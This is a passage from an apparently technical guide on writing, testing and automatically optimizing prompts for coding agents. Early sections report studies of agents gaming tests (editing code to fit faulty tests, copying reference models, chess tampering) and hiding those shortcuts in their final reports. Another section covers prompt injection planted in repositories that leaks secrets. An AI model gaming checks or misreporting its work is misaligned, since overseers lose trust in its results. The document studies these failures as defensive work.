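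The zero cheating rates are also somewhat uncertain, because each model had only 40 runs with the guidance. A model that cheats 7% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not cheating in any of them. The tasks were tiny, and the researchers had written the guidance for the exact conflict the agents would meet, but a developer can't foresee every conflict in a real repository.

When nobody has said whether the test or the specification takes priority, an agent's choice to fit its code to a faulty test is debatable, but hiding that choice is harder to defend. Two language models judged the 467 runs that involved cheating. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but it explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of the final reports and implied in 22% that the code followed the specification. In one report, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its temperature converter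 "preserves the test suite's explicit 100°C calibration expectation", which sounds like careful work. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Models that cheat at similar rates can therefore differ greatly in how often they tell the user.

The auditor warning clearly reduced cheating only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated about as often with the warning as without it, but in the runs where they cheated, the warning made them much more likely to consider whether someone would notice.

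Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for such tests. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti described to it.

### When telling a model not to cheat fails

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had much less success with instructions in 2025. None of the several prompt changes it tried really helped, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, which describes a small replication of one of METR's tests. In that test, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a language model while keeping the trained model almost the same as a reference copy. The loophole was to skip the training and submit the reference copy.

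In the repeat, OpenAI's o3 exploited a loophole in all ten runs. Adding "you can't just copy the reference model" made no difference, and neither did a much longer and clearer prompt that included the same prohibition. The experimenter then added "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", and o3 cheated in three of ten runs. That drop is too large to plausibly be chance, even allowing for the other wordings tried. But when the experimenter rewrote the request as a casual message from a colleague, without the threat, o3 went back to cheating.

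*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes tests of o3 in other settings. In a chess game against an opponent too strong to beat, "Please don't cheat" cut o3's rate of tampering from 72% to 12%. The same words hardly helped on a simplified version of METR's task, where o3 cheated 98% of the time without them. A longer request that mentioned copying the reference solution did help there, although a similar prohibition had failed in the repeat of METR's test. One difference is that the simplified version asked for a plan and code in a single reply, whereas the repeat used a full agent. A rule that works in a quick test may therefore fail in the harness people use.

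Prohibitions can also redirect cheating. In the security puzzles, agents searched the web for solutions on 161 tasks without the strict rule and 25 with it, but the number of tasks on which they probed the test setup for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed the setup only when given the rule. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

Training may explain some of this persistence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The trained models exploited flaws in their tasks 32% to 170% more often. Explicit prohibitions and an option to give up reduced this behavior substantially but did not end it.

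### How phrasing affects hostile text in a repository

Some rules protect the user from attackers, who may plant harmful content in a repository that the agent reads. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the user's phrasing affects how often such attacks succeed. They planted harmful content in 20 real projects and asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. They wrote each request in a plain version and in three styles based on real prompts (chatty and vague, very short, and full of typos), and tested with and without added skills and security rules. They did 1,920 runs and counted an attack as successful if a planted secret left the test environment.

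Phrasing had a small effect. Attacks succeeded in about 19% of runs with very short requests, 24% with plain ones and 26% with typos. The differences between styles were barely statistically significant overall (p = 0.048), and the increase with typos was not significant on its own. The researchers picked these three styles out of 15 because they stood out in a preliminary test, so a typical change of phrasing probably matters less. The type of task mattered far more, with success rates ranging from 9% for fixing a bug to 46% for running the tests.

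Zhu and colleagues explain the result for short requests in two conflicting ways. They suggest in one passage that the agent explores more thoroughly and discovers the planted files, but argue in another that it does less work and stops before it triggers the attack. Their data fit the second explanation better. Agents given short requests read the planted file about as often as the others and did not warn the user more often. In the example they describe, the agent made 37 tool calls instead of 52. If the second explanation is right, short requests are a poor safeguard, since an agent that checks less of its work may also miss more bugs.

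Explicit security rules made agents issue warnings more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. According to Zhu and colleagues, the warnings often came too late to prevent harm.

### How far to rely on a better-worded rule

Improving the wording takes little effort and often works very well. A few lines of text cut cheating from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5% in the security puzzles and eliminated it in the 280 runs that included guidance on contradictions. Honest performance did not fall overall in either *ImpossibleBench* or the security puzzles. The gains look most dependable when the text settles something the agent would otherwise have to guess, such as which of two instructions takes priority.

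The argument against relying on wording is that the same text has very different effects on different models and tasks. If one sentence can cut a model's cheating rate from 100% to zero, an update to the system prompt or a conflicting line in a context file might raise it again. Even a low rate can be too high. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks and handles 200 tasks a week will break it about twice a week. This matters most when the damage may be permanent, as with a deleted database, rather than something a reviewer can undo, such as an edited test.

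Both arguments are sound. A team should always write the clear rule, and where a single violation would do serious damage, it should also make the action impossible. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of how to detect such shortcuts, removing "by any means necessary" from the prompt did not reduce them (16.3% with the phrase and 19.5% without). With read-only tests, the rate was 0.9%, but this was measured on a different set of problems, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two rates.

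Controls in code have to block the particular way the agent cheats. In *hacktrace*, 570 of the 593 shortcuts taken without the phrase were edits to tests, which read-only test files prevent. In the runs by Ozer and Nti, 440 of the 467 cheating agents changed their own code to satisfy the faulty test, which read-only test files would not have stopped. Hidden tests reduced cheating to almost zero in *ImpossibleBench*, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

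### Testing one rule under several wordings

1. Write down what the rule forbids and what the agent should do when the rule conflicts with the task. Check that the sentence really is a prohibition. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists as a violation a case in which an agent added a test file after reading that it "DON'T have to modify" the tests. Those words can mean only that it needn't.
2. Prepare a version without the rule, the current version, and several rewordings with exactly the same content. Test additions such as a reason, a threat or a way out as separate versions, since they change more than the wording.
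3. Include tasks on which breaking the rule would help the agent succeed. Add ordinary tasks to see whether the rule makes the agent refuse or abandon honest work.
4. Use the real harness and repeat every version, including the current one, to allow for chance. If n independent runs contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%.
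5. Judge conduct from the files and from logs that the agent can't change. Score the honesty of its final report separately.
6. Look for new kinds of violation as well as the one that the rule names.
7. Report the violation rate for each wording, including the worst, and describe each severe violation individually.
8. If any reasonable wording gives a rate that the team can't accept, enforce the rule in code and test again. Repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the harness changes.

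## Standing instructions, new models and prompts that stop working

One bad line in a system prompt can affect everyone who uses the agent, and most of them never see it.

### The Claude Code incident of April 2026

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 together with a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the new model tended to write a lot, which helped it on hard problems but used more tokens. The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran had shown a regression.

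Users had been complaining about Claude Code since March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the length limits on April 20, four days after releasing them.

The 3% figure is only a rough estimate of the harm. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of runs or say whether the drop is in percentage points. One of many evaluations may drop by chance, though chance is less likely to explain a drop for both models. Anthropic also writes that the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't identify.

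The first tests could have missed the drop because they had too few runs. With the typical noise described earlier, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4 runs of each prompt on 500 tasks, or 40 runs on 50 tasks. The first tests may also have lacked the kind of task on which the line hurt performance. This second explanation fits Anthropic's account better, since a broader set of evaluations revealed the problem.

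Two changes unrelated to prompt wording also contributed to the complaints. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Deleting most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning did little harm in the experiment described earlier, but the effects of this bug suggest that result may not carry over to long sessions with a user.

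The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files, in which Stella Laurenzo found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first to editing first. The audit is useful evidence of that shift, but it doesn't show which of the three changes caused it. InfoQ also argues that one user's workaround confirms that the length limits did harm, but this is weak evidence because the workaround targeted five problems at once and only one person reported an improvement.

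### Why a prompt becomes tied to one model

Many lines in a system prompt correct a habit of a particular model. If the next model doesn't have that habit, the line may be useless or may push the new model too far the other way. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than earlier models, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends reconsidering instructions such as "be concise". The guide also warns that Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and supplies a prompt that tells it to continue.

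OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says that old prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed more help, and that these instructions can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. It recommends treating GPT-5.5 as a new family of models and starting again from the smallest prompt that works.

Advice can also reverse within a year or so. Anthropic told users of its Claude 4 models that they might have to ask for extra effort that earlier models had made unprompted. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

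Even a model's developer may find its habits hard to describe. Anthropic's report on the incident calls Opus 4.7 quite verbose compared with its predecessor, but the company's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* says it is less verbose by default than Opus 4.6. Both could be true of different tasks, since the guide says the model gives short answers to simple lookups and longer ones for open-ended analysis. If so, a fixed word limit would help on some tasks and hurt on others.

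These guides are good evidence that habits differ between models, because labs see far more of their own models' failures than anyone else does. But the guides rarely include measurements, so they provide little evidence of how much an outdated line hurts performance. The 80% cut is an exception, but "no measurable loss" is only as reliable as the evaluations, and the length limits had passed Anthropic's tests too.

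The lines in a context file also affect one another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that models which follow instructions better can perform poorly when instructions are vague or conflicting, especially in context files. An older model might have ignored one of two conflicting lines, while a newer one tries to follow both. Such conflicts can build up because people seldom delete old lines. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,303 context files, found that they grow through frequent small additions.

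A developer who changes only the model's name may also change the order of the prompt. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main programming interface puts the contents of its "instructions" field after the rest of the input.

### Models trained with a particular harness

A model trained in one harness can come to depend on that harness's tools, instructions and output formats. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another harness. Models without that fine-tuning varied far less.

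Their own results suggest that the problem is usually small for widely used models. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Changing the harness replaces the system prompt, tools and context handling all at once, but on the 45 hardest tasks it changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models, although Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least.

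Some pairings of model and harness were much worse than others. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The gap coincided with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A team therefore can't assume that the harness that suited its last model will suit the next one.

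The maker's own harness is not always the best choice either. In *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests moving code between operating systems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24 of 91 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in Claude Code. That gap could be chance. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect even a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

### What happens when a tuned prompt moves

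A prompt tuned for one model may do worse on a new model than the new model's default prompt, or it may beat the default but do worse than a prompt tuned for the new model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the second kind of loss.

Prompts were tuned for two models on 54 sets of practice problems, and GPT-5 then summarized how the two models' prompts differed. For a new task, GPT-5 used this summary to rewrite the first model's prompt for the second. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent.

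| Model | Default prompt | Prompt tuned for o4-mini | Prompt adapted to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 38.6% | 42.2% | not applicable |
| o3 | 32.0% | 33.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The prompt tuned for o4-mini did no visible harm on the other models, but it lost most of its benefit. Its gain fell from 3.6 points on o4-mini to 1.4 on o3 and 1.0 on Llama, and the gains on o3 and Llama could easily be chance. Adapting the prompt raised o3's score by another 12.6 points, which is too much to be ordinary run-to-run variation. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 27.39%, but they divided by the new score. Their own formula divides by the old score, which gives 37.7%.

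It is less clear that the adapted prompt worked because it suited o3 in particular, since GPT-5 may have written a prompt that was better for any model. Running the adapted prompt on o4-mini would help settle this, but the SWE-bench results don't include that test. The paper's main results on short programming problems are even less informative about transfer, because the "direct transfer" prompt there was GPT-4o's default prompt, which nobody had tuned for GPT-4o.

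Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested transfer between more models, but on 559 chess puzzles rather than code. They took the best prompt found for each of seven models and ran it three times on other models. In 31 of the 49 pairings, the transferred prompt scored higher than the common starting prompt. It scored lower in 16 and the same in 2. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, which was found for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. Another prompt raised the scores of all seven models it was transferred to, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. A prompt's gain on its own model was therefore a poor guide to whether it would help other models.

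*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts among 11 models and found that accuracy on a language-reasoning test fell by an average of 1.4%. For a given pair of models, the effect also depended on which one the prompt came from.

Whole harnesses seem to transfer better than tuned prompts. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, and all six other models it tested also improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) found gains on all five alternative setups. Barbaste and colleagues note that the gains in the second study came from tools, control code and memory, and that the system prompt alone did not produce them. Almost any model can benefit from a tool that reports errors clearly, but it may get no help from a prompt line written to correct another model's habit.

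*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably between models, but that rules for output formats and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. The tasks involved producing structured data, so the evidence about coding agents is indirect, but it suggests checking the formatting rules first when an agent breaks after a change of model.

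A model upgrade can introduce errors that average scores don't show. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents answer a query. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right. A second prompt produced much higher rates of these new errors in nearly all the model families tested. The number of new errors after an upgrade therefore depends partly on the prompt already in use.

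### Changing a live prompt

Each version of the prompt needs a number, and each session's log should record that number along with the model, the reasoning effort and the harness version. Without this record, a team can't tell which of several recent changes led to a complaint. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends staying on one model version where possible, rerunning evaluations after every update and keeping a few "canary" tasks that reveal typical changes in behavior. Users of a commercial agent can run canary tasks too, since its maker may change the system prompt without telling them.

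When the model and the prompt both need to change, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing the new model with the old prompt first, then changing the prompt. Also testing the new prompt on the old model shows whether the prompt helps in general or only with the new model. Anthropic released its length limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so comparing users' experience before and after that day could not separate the effects of the two changes.

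The team should then test the change on every model that will receive it. If a line helps only one model, the harness code should include it only for that model. Anthropic introduced its length limits while preparing for Opus 4.7, but they also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model, and it now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. The team can also move some rules out of the prompt and into configuration. Barbaste and colleagues found that the makers of several agents did this between April and July 2026.

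Anthropic is also adding gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release, for any change that might make the agent less capable. A team can use the new prompt in a small share of sessions and compare them with sessions that use the old prompt. Comparing sessions from the same days is important because the mix of tasks may change from week to week.

Each session should keep the same prompt throughout. With GPT-6.2, editing an earlier message makes OpenAI's interface drop the model's saved reasoning, which can lower the quality of its answers. Switching prompts mid-session could therefore cause a problem much like Claude Code's lost reasoning.

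### What it costs to test 40 lines

Suppose a system prompt has 40 lines, and a team wants to find any line that raises or lowers the success rate by 3 points. It needs the complete prompt and 40 versions with one line missing, which makes 41 versions. With 500 tasks and typical noise, each version needs 4 runs:

41 × 4 × 500 = 82,000 attempts

At the average costs Kim and colleagues report, this would come to about $1,100 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $27,000 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Finding effects of 2 points takes 9 runs per version, or 184,500 attempts. The team would have to pay again for each model.

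Forty comparisons also produce false alarms. Even if no line has any effect, about two will appear to matter at the usual 5% error rate, so the team should use new runs to retest any line that appears to matter.

Removing lines in groups takes fewer attempts. Eight groups of five lines need only 9 versions, or 18,000 attempts, and testing each line in one group that matters takes another 10,000. But if a group contains both a helpful line and a harmful one, their effects may cancel out.

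Removing many lines also makes the prompt shorter, which can help by itself. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested this with records of earlier work that a memory system added to a coding agent's prompt. Deleting the lines suspected of causing harm raised the average number of successful runs out of four by 0.60, while deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48. A team that removes a large block should therefore compare the result with that of removing an equally large block of unrelated lines instead.

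Rules of conduct can be worth keeping even if removing them doesn't lower the success rate, so they need the tests described in the previous section.

### When lines interact

Removing one line at a time can give misleading results when two lines affect each other. The table shows two invented examples. In the first, both lines ask the agent to run the tests. In the second, one line limits message length and the other asks the agent to explain each edit.

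| Version of the prompt | Both lines ask for tests | Length limit and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines present | 60% | 57% |
| First line removed | 60% | 60% |
| Second line removed | 60% | 60% |
| Both lines removed | 52% | 60% |

In the first example, removing either line alone changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both loses 8 points. In the second, removing either line gains 3 points, so both look harmful, but they only do harm together. A test of the length limit would have found no problem before someone added the request for explanations.

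The size of an interaction is the score with both lines, minus the two scores with one line, plus the score with neither. It is 60 − 60 − 60 + 52 = −8 points in the first example and 57 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −3 in the second. This calculation combines four noisy averages, so it needs twice as many runs per version as a comparison of two averages. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes 8 runs of each of the four versions, or 16,000 attempts. Forty lines form 780 pairs, and testing them all would take about 3.3 million attempts. A more practical approach is to test only pairs that concern the same behavior or seem to conflict, and to retest the remaining lines after each deletion.

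A Plackett–Burman design tests many lines at once by removing about half of them from each version. For 40 lines it needs 44 versions, arranged so that each line is present in half of them and, for any two lines, the four combinations of present and absent appear equally often. Running each version once takes 22,000 attempts. If the lines' effects add up, this can detect effects of about 1.3 points, because every run provides information about every line. But an interaction between two lines can distort the estimates for others, so the team should check any important result directly. The team also has to keep lines that the harness depends on. For example, mini-SWE-agent's prompt specifies the command that submits finished work, and without that line an agent might fix the bug and never submit the fix. *CASPER* (2026) describes a revision that renamed this command.

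For a new model, it may be cheaper to follow OpenAI's advice and start with a very short prompt. Detecting a 3-point difference between it and the old prompt takes only 4,000 attempts. Before adopting the short prompt, the team should decide how large a loss it could accept and check that the margin of error excludes anything larger. It can then add lines back where trajectories show a repeated mistake. The resulting prompt may not suit other models. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), one prompt cut to the minimum for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models tested.

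## How prompts are generated automatically

Tuning a prompt by hand for every new model takes a lot of work, so a team may have a language model write the prompt instead. Automatic prompt generation can mean rewriting each user request, writing a context file for a repository, or searching for a better system prompt. These tasks need different inputs and run at different times, so evidence that one works is weak evidence that the others do.

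### Three jobs

| Job | What it needs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a user request | The request, and sometimes rules, project files or an error message | Before each task, or after a failed attempt |
| Writing a context file | The repository, and sometimes tasks to test the file on | Once, then again when the project changes |
| Searching for a system prompt | A starting prompt, scored tasks, the model that will use the prompt, and a budget | Before release, then again for each new model |

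A program that rewrites requests often receives only the request, so it can't supply missing information such as the user's time zone. If it adds a time zone anyway, the agent will treat that guess as an instruction.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter of this kind. They took 12,000 instructions, made ten altered versions of each, and had a language model grade the answers. The instructions with high and steady grades more often contained technical terms, such as "algorithm", and explicit directions, such as "step-by-step explanation". Their rewriter therefore adds both, and they report that it reduced the variation in grades on code generation by 40.7%. But one of their examples turns "fix the code" into "debug the implementation based on syntax standards". The bug in the monthly report is in the logic, so that rewrite would send an agent looking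 for the wrong problem. A model's grades are also much weaker evidence that a program works than test results are.

An agent can write a context file by reading the repository and recording the build commands, layout and conventions it finds. This takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether the file helps. Another approach, which takes more compute, is to try several versions of the file on real tasks. *Skill Issues* (2026) did this for six skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, in this case work on a data platform.

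Searching for a system prompt usually takes the most compute, because every candidate has to be tried on tasks. But the team runs the search only once per model, and every user gets the result. The same kind of search can also improve a context file or the rules that a request rewriter follows.

### The optimizer loop

A prompt optimizer starts with an existing prompt, a budget, and tasks divided into training, validation and held-out sets. Most optimizers then follow roughly the same steps:

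1. Propose a new prompt, usually by asking a language model to change an existing one.
2. Run the agent with the new prompt on some training tasks.
3. Score the results. For a coding agent, this usually means running tests.
4. Revise the prompt in light of the scores and, in newer methods, the trajectories.
5. Select which prompts to keep, using the validation tasks, and which one to change next. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
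6. Check the winner against the original prompt on the held-out tasks.

The last step is necessary because the winning prompt's score is partly luck, especially when there are many candidates. If a search scores 20 equally good prompts once each on 50 validation tasks, with typical noise, the winner's score will be about 9 points too high.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop more finely into seven operations: select, rollout (running the agent), analyze, mutate, validate, gate and record. The gate is the rule for whether to keep a new version. This division makes optimizers easier to compare, since two may propose changes in the same way but differ in what they keep.

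### Early optimizers

APE, from 2022, had a language model propose instructions and kept the ones that scored best. *Evolving Excellence* (Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025) notes that APE beat human-written prompts on 19 of 24 language tasks. OPRO, from 2023, also showed the model earlier prompts with their scores so that it could build on them.

DSPy, also from 2023, is a framework for programs that call language models several times. The developer describes the inputs and outputs of each call, and an optimizer generates the prompts. One optimizer, MIPROv2, chooses instructions and worked examples together. According to *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), MIPROv2 first collects examples from successful runs, then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using a statistical model of past scores to choose the next one. In the paper's tests, MIPROv2 chose from 18 instructions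 and 18 sets of examples.

These methods learn mainly from scores, which show that a prompt failed on a task but not why. Worked examples are also awkward for coding agents, because one complete bug fix can be longer than all the other instructions combined.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, learns from trajectories as well as scores. It divides its tasks into a feedback set, which the proposing model learns from, and a validation set. It scores the starting prompt on every validation task and puts it in a pool. Each round then has five steps:

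1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on three random feedback tasks and record the trajectories, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as compiler errors.
3. Have a language model read all of this, work out which instructions led to success or failure, and write a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the old prompt's.
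5. If the new prompt passes, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

Agrawal and colleagues call step 3 reflection. They instruct the model to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, along with any strategy that seems to work in general. For example, one system answers questions by searching twice, and its starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA added an explanation that the second query should look for what the first search missed. It also added an example in which the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should search for the region. Most of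 this is new information rather than new phrasing, which fits the earlier evidence from RealSWE that content matters more than style.

The acceptance test in step 4 takes few runs but is unreliable. Suppose the old prompt solves each of the three tasks half the time. An equally good new prompt will pass 34% of the time, and one that raises the success rate from 50% to 60% will pass only 44% of the time. So the test saves validation runs by removing some bad prompts, but it rejects many good ones.

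If a system has several prompts, GEPA changes one per round, taking them in turn. An optional merge step combines two candidates that descend from the same prompt but contain improvements to different parts of the system. Merging does not help a coding agent with a single system prompt. In the published results, scores with and without merging were identical on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the system had only one prompt.

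### Why GEPA can keep a prompt with a lower average

An optimizer that always revises its best prompt can get stuck because every new candidate starts from the same strategy. GEPA instead keeps prompts that score best on at least one validation task. The table shows an invented example with three prompts and four tasks, where 1 means solved and 0 means failed.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
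|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

Prompt B ties for best on tasks 1 and 2, but A solves everything B does plus task 3, so GEPA drops B as a starting point. Prompt C has the lowest average, but GEPA keeps it because it is the only one that solves task 4. GEPA then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, weighted by how many tasks each is best on. A has a three in four chance of being picked, and C has a one in four chance.

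C may contain an instruction that task 4 requires, and a revision might keep it and fix the rest. If the search ended now, GEPA would still return A. But when each prompt gets only one run per task, C may have solved task 4 by luck, in which case the rule makes the search use part of its budget on a bad prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always changing the best prompt and 5.1 for choosing among the top four. This is good evidence that some variety helps, though it comes from one small model.

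### GEPA's published results and budget

The main tests covered six benchmarks: answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following formatting instructions, protecting private data, and two sets of mathematics problems. None involved a coding agent. The table shows average scores across the six.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
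| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model itself, and TextGrad is another optimizer that uses written feedback. GEPA's gains were uneven. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the score on one question-answering benchmark from 42.3 to 62.3. The instruction-following score rose by 1.7 points, or about 5 tasks out of 294, which could easily be chance. GRPO did better than GEPA on one of the mathematics sets.

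According to the paper's abstract, GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This figure comes from the instruction-following benchmark and counts only the 678 runs before GEPA found its best prompt. The whole search took 3,593 runs on that benchmark and an average of 3,936 across all six, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Users can't know in advance when the best prompt will appear, so they should expect to need about a sixth as many runs as GRPO. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA cost $86 for all six benchmarks.

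Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Much more of the gain carried over than when *PromptBridge* moved a prompt from o4-mini to o3. One likely reason is that facts about a task are useful to any model.

Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to write fast code for an AMD chip. GPT-4o got up to ten attempts per program, with error messages after each, and its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With a single prompt from GEPA, its programs used 26.85%. The optimizer was scored on the same programs it worked on, since the aim was to solve those tasks. It also received passages from technical manuals that matched the compiler's errors. The result shows that an optimizer can collect useful facts, but it provides no evidence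 about new tasks.

### Evolving rules for rewriting failed requests

*From Failing to Passing* (Akli, Akli and colleagues, July 2026) uses a similar search for the first of the three jobs. It evolves a short list of rules for rewriting programming problems that a model has failed to solve. Each rule has a condition, an edit and any exceptions. For example, one rule rewrites limits stated in mathematical symbols as plain English and keeps the same numbers. The rules may restate or reorder information, but they must not add facts or change the sample inputs and outputs.

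In the search, GPT-4o-mini applies the rules, a second model writes the program, and a third, GPT-5-mini, revises the rules. The search starts from six handwritten rules. In each round, GPT-5-mini is told which problems the rules fixed, which they caused to fail, and which still failed or still passed. It keeps the rules behind the successes, narrows those that did harm, and can add up to two new ones. The search also tries deleting a random rule or merging two lists. A list can have at most ten rules of up to 45 words each.

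A revised list has to solve at least one more problem than its parent on 40 fresh problems. After ten rounds, the winner is chosen on another 100 problems and tested on 300 more. The 40-problem check is weak for the same reason as GEPA's acceptance test. Merged lists skip it. Of the other 144 candidates, 60 (42%) passed. A useless change that flipped eight of the 40 results at random would pass 36% of the time.

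When a program fails, a model first rewrites the problem using the error message, which includes the input and correct output of the first failing test. If the new program also fails, the method applies the rules to the original problem. The first stage therefore adds information from the tests, so only the second comes close to pure rewording. Akli and colleagues report that the two stages together repaired 12% to 26% of the failures by the models they tuned the rules for.

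Four kinds of rule appeared in all four searches, including rules that explain technical terms, replace mathematical symbols, and make function names neutral. The researchers take this as a sign that the rules capture general patterns. But all four searches began with handwritten rules, which makes agreement more likely. A search that started from an empty list also produced the rule about symbols, but its list did not help on the test problems, so the handwritten rules probably contributed a lot.

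The rules would also need changes before a coding agent could use them. The rule about function names exempts names that an online judge requires, but in a repository, a neutral name could make a correct fix fail the hidden tests, as in the `get_annotation` case.

### A search over a coding agent's instructions

Artemis, a commercial optimizer from TurinTech AI, can change an agent's prompts, tool descriptions and settings. The user supplies the agent's code, a benchmark and a goal in ordinary language. Artemis finds the text and settings it could change, and language models then write variations and combine parts of successful versions. To save money, Artemis first filters candidates with cheap checks, such as ratings by a model, and runs only the promising ones on the benchmark.

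Brookes and colleagues, many of whom work for TurinTech, applied it to mini-SWE-agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the SWE-Perf benchmark, whose 140 tasks involve making Python code in real projects run faster. The original configuration asked for "general improvements" and listed two methods, algorithm optimization and caching. The new one told the agent to find the main bottleneck, analyze the code's complexity before changing it, and check that the output stayed identical. Again, the search added instructions instead of only rephrasing the old ones. The researchers report a 10.1% higher performance score.

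The search took nine hours, with three generations and a population of three. One full run of the benchmark takes 20 to 30 hours and costs $30 to $60. Unless many runs were done in parallel, the search must have chosen between candidates mostly by using the quick checks or small sets of tasks.

### What the average score leaves out

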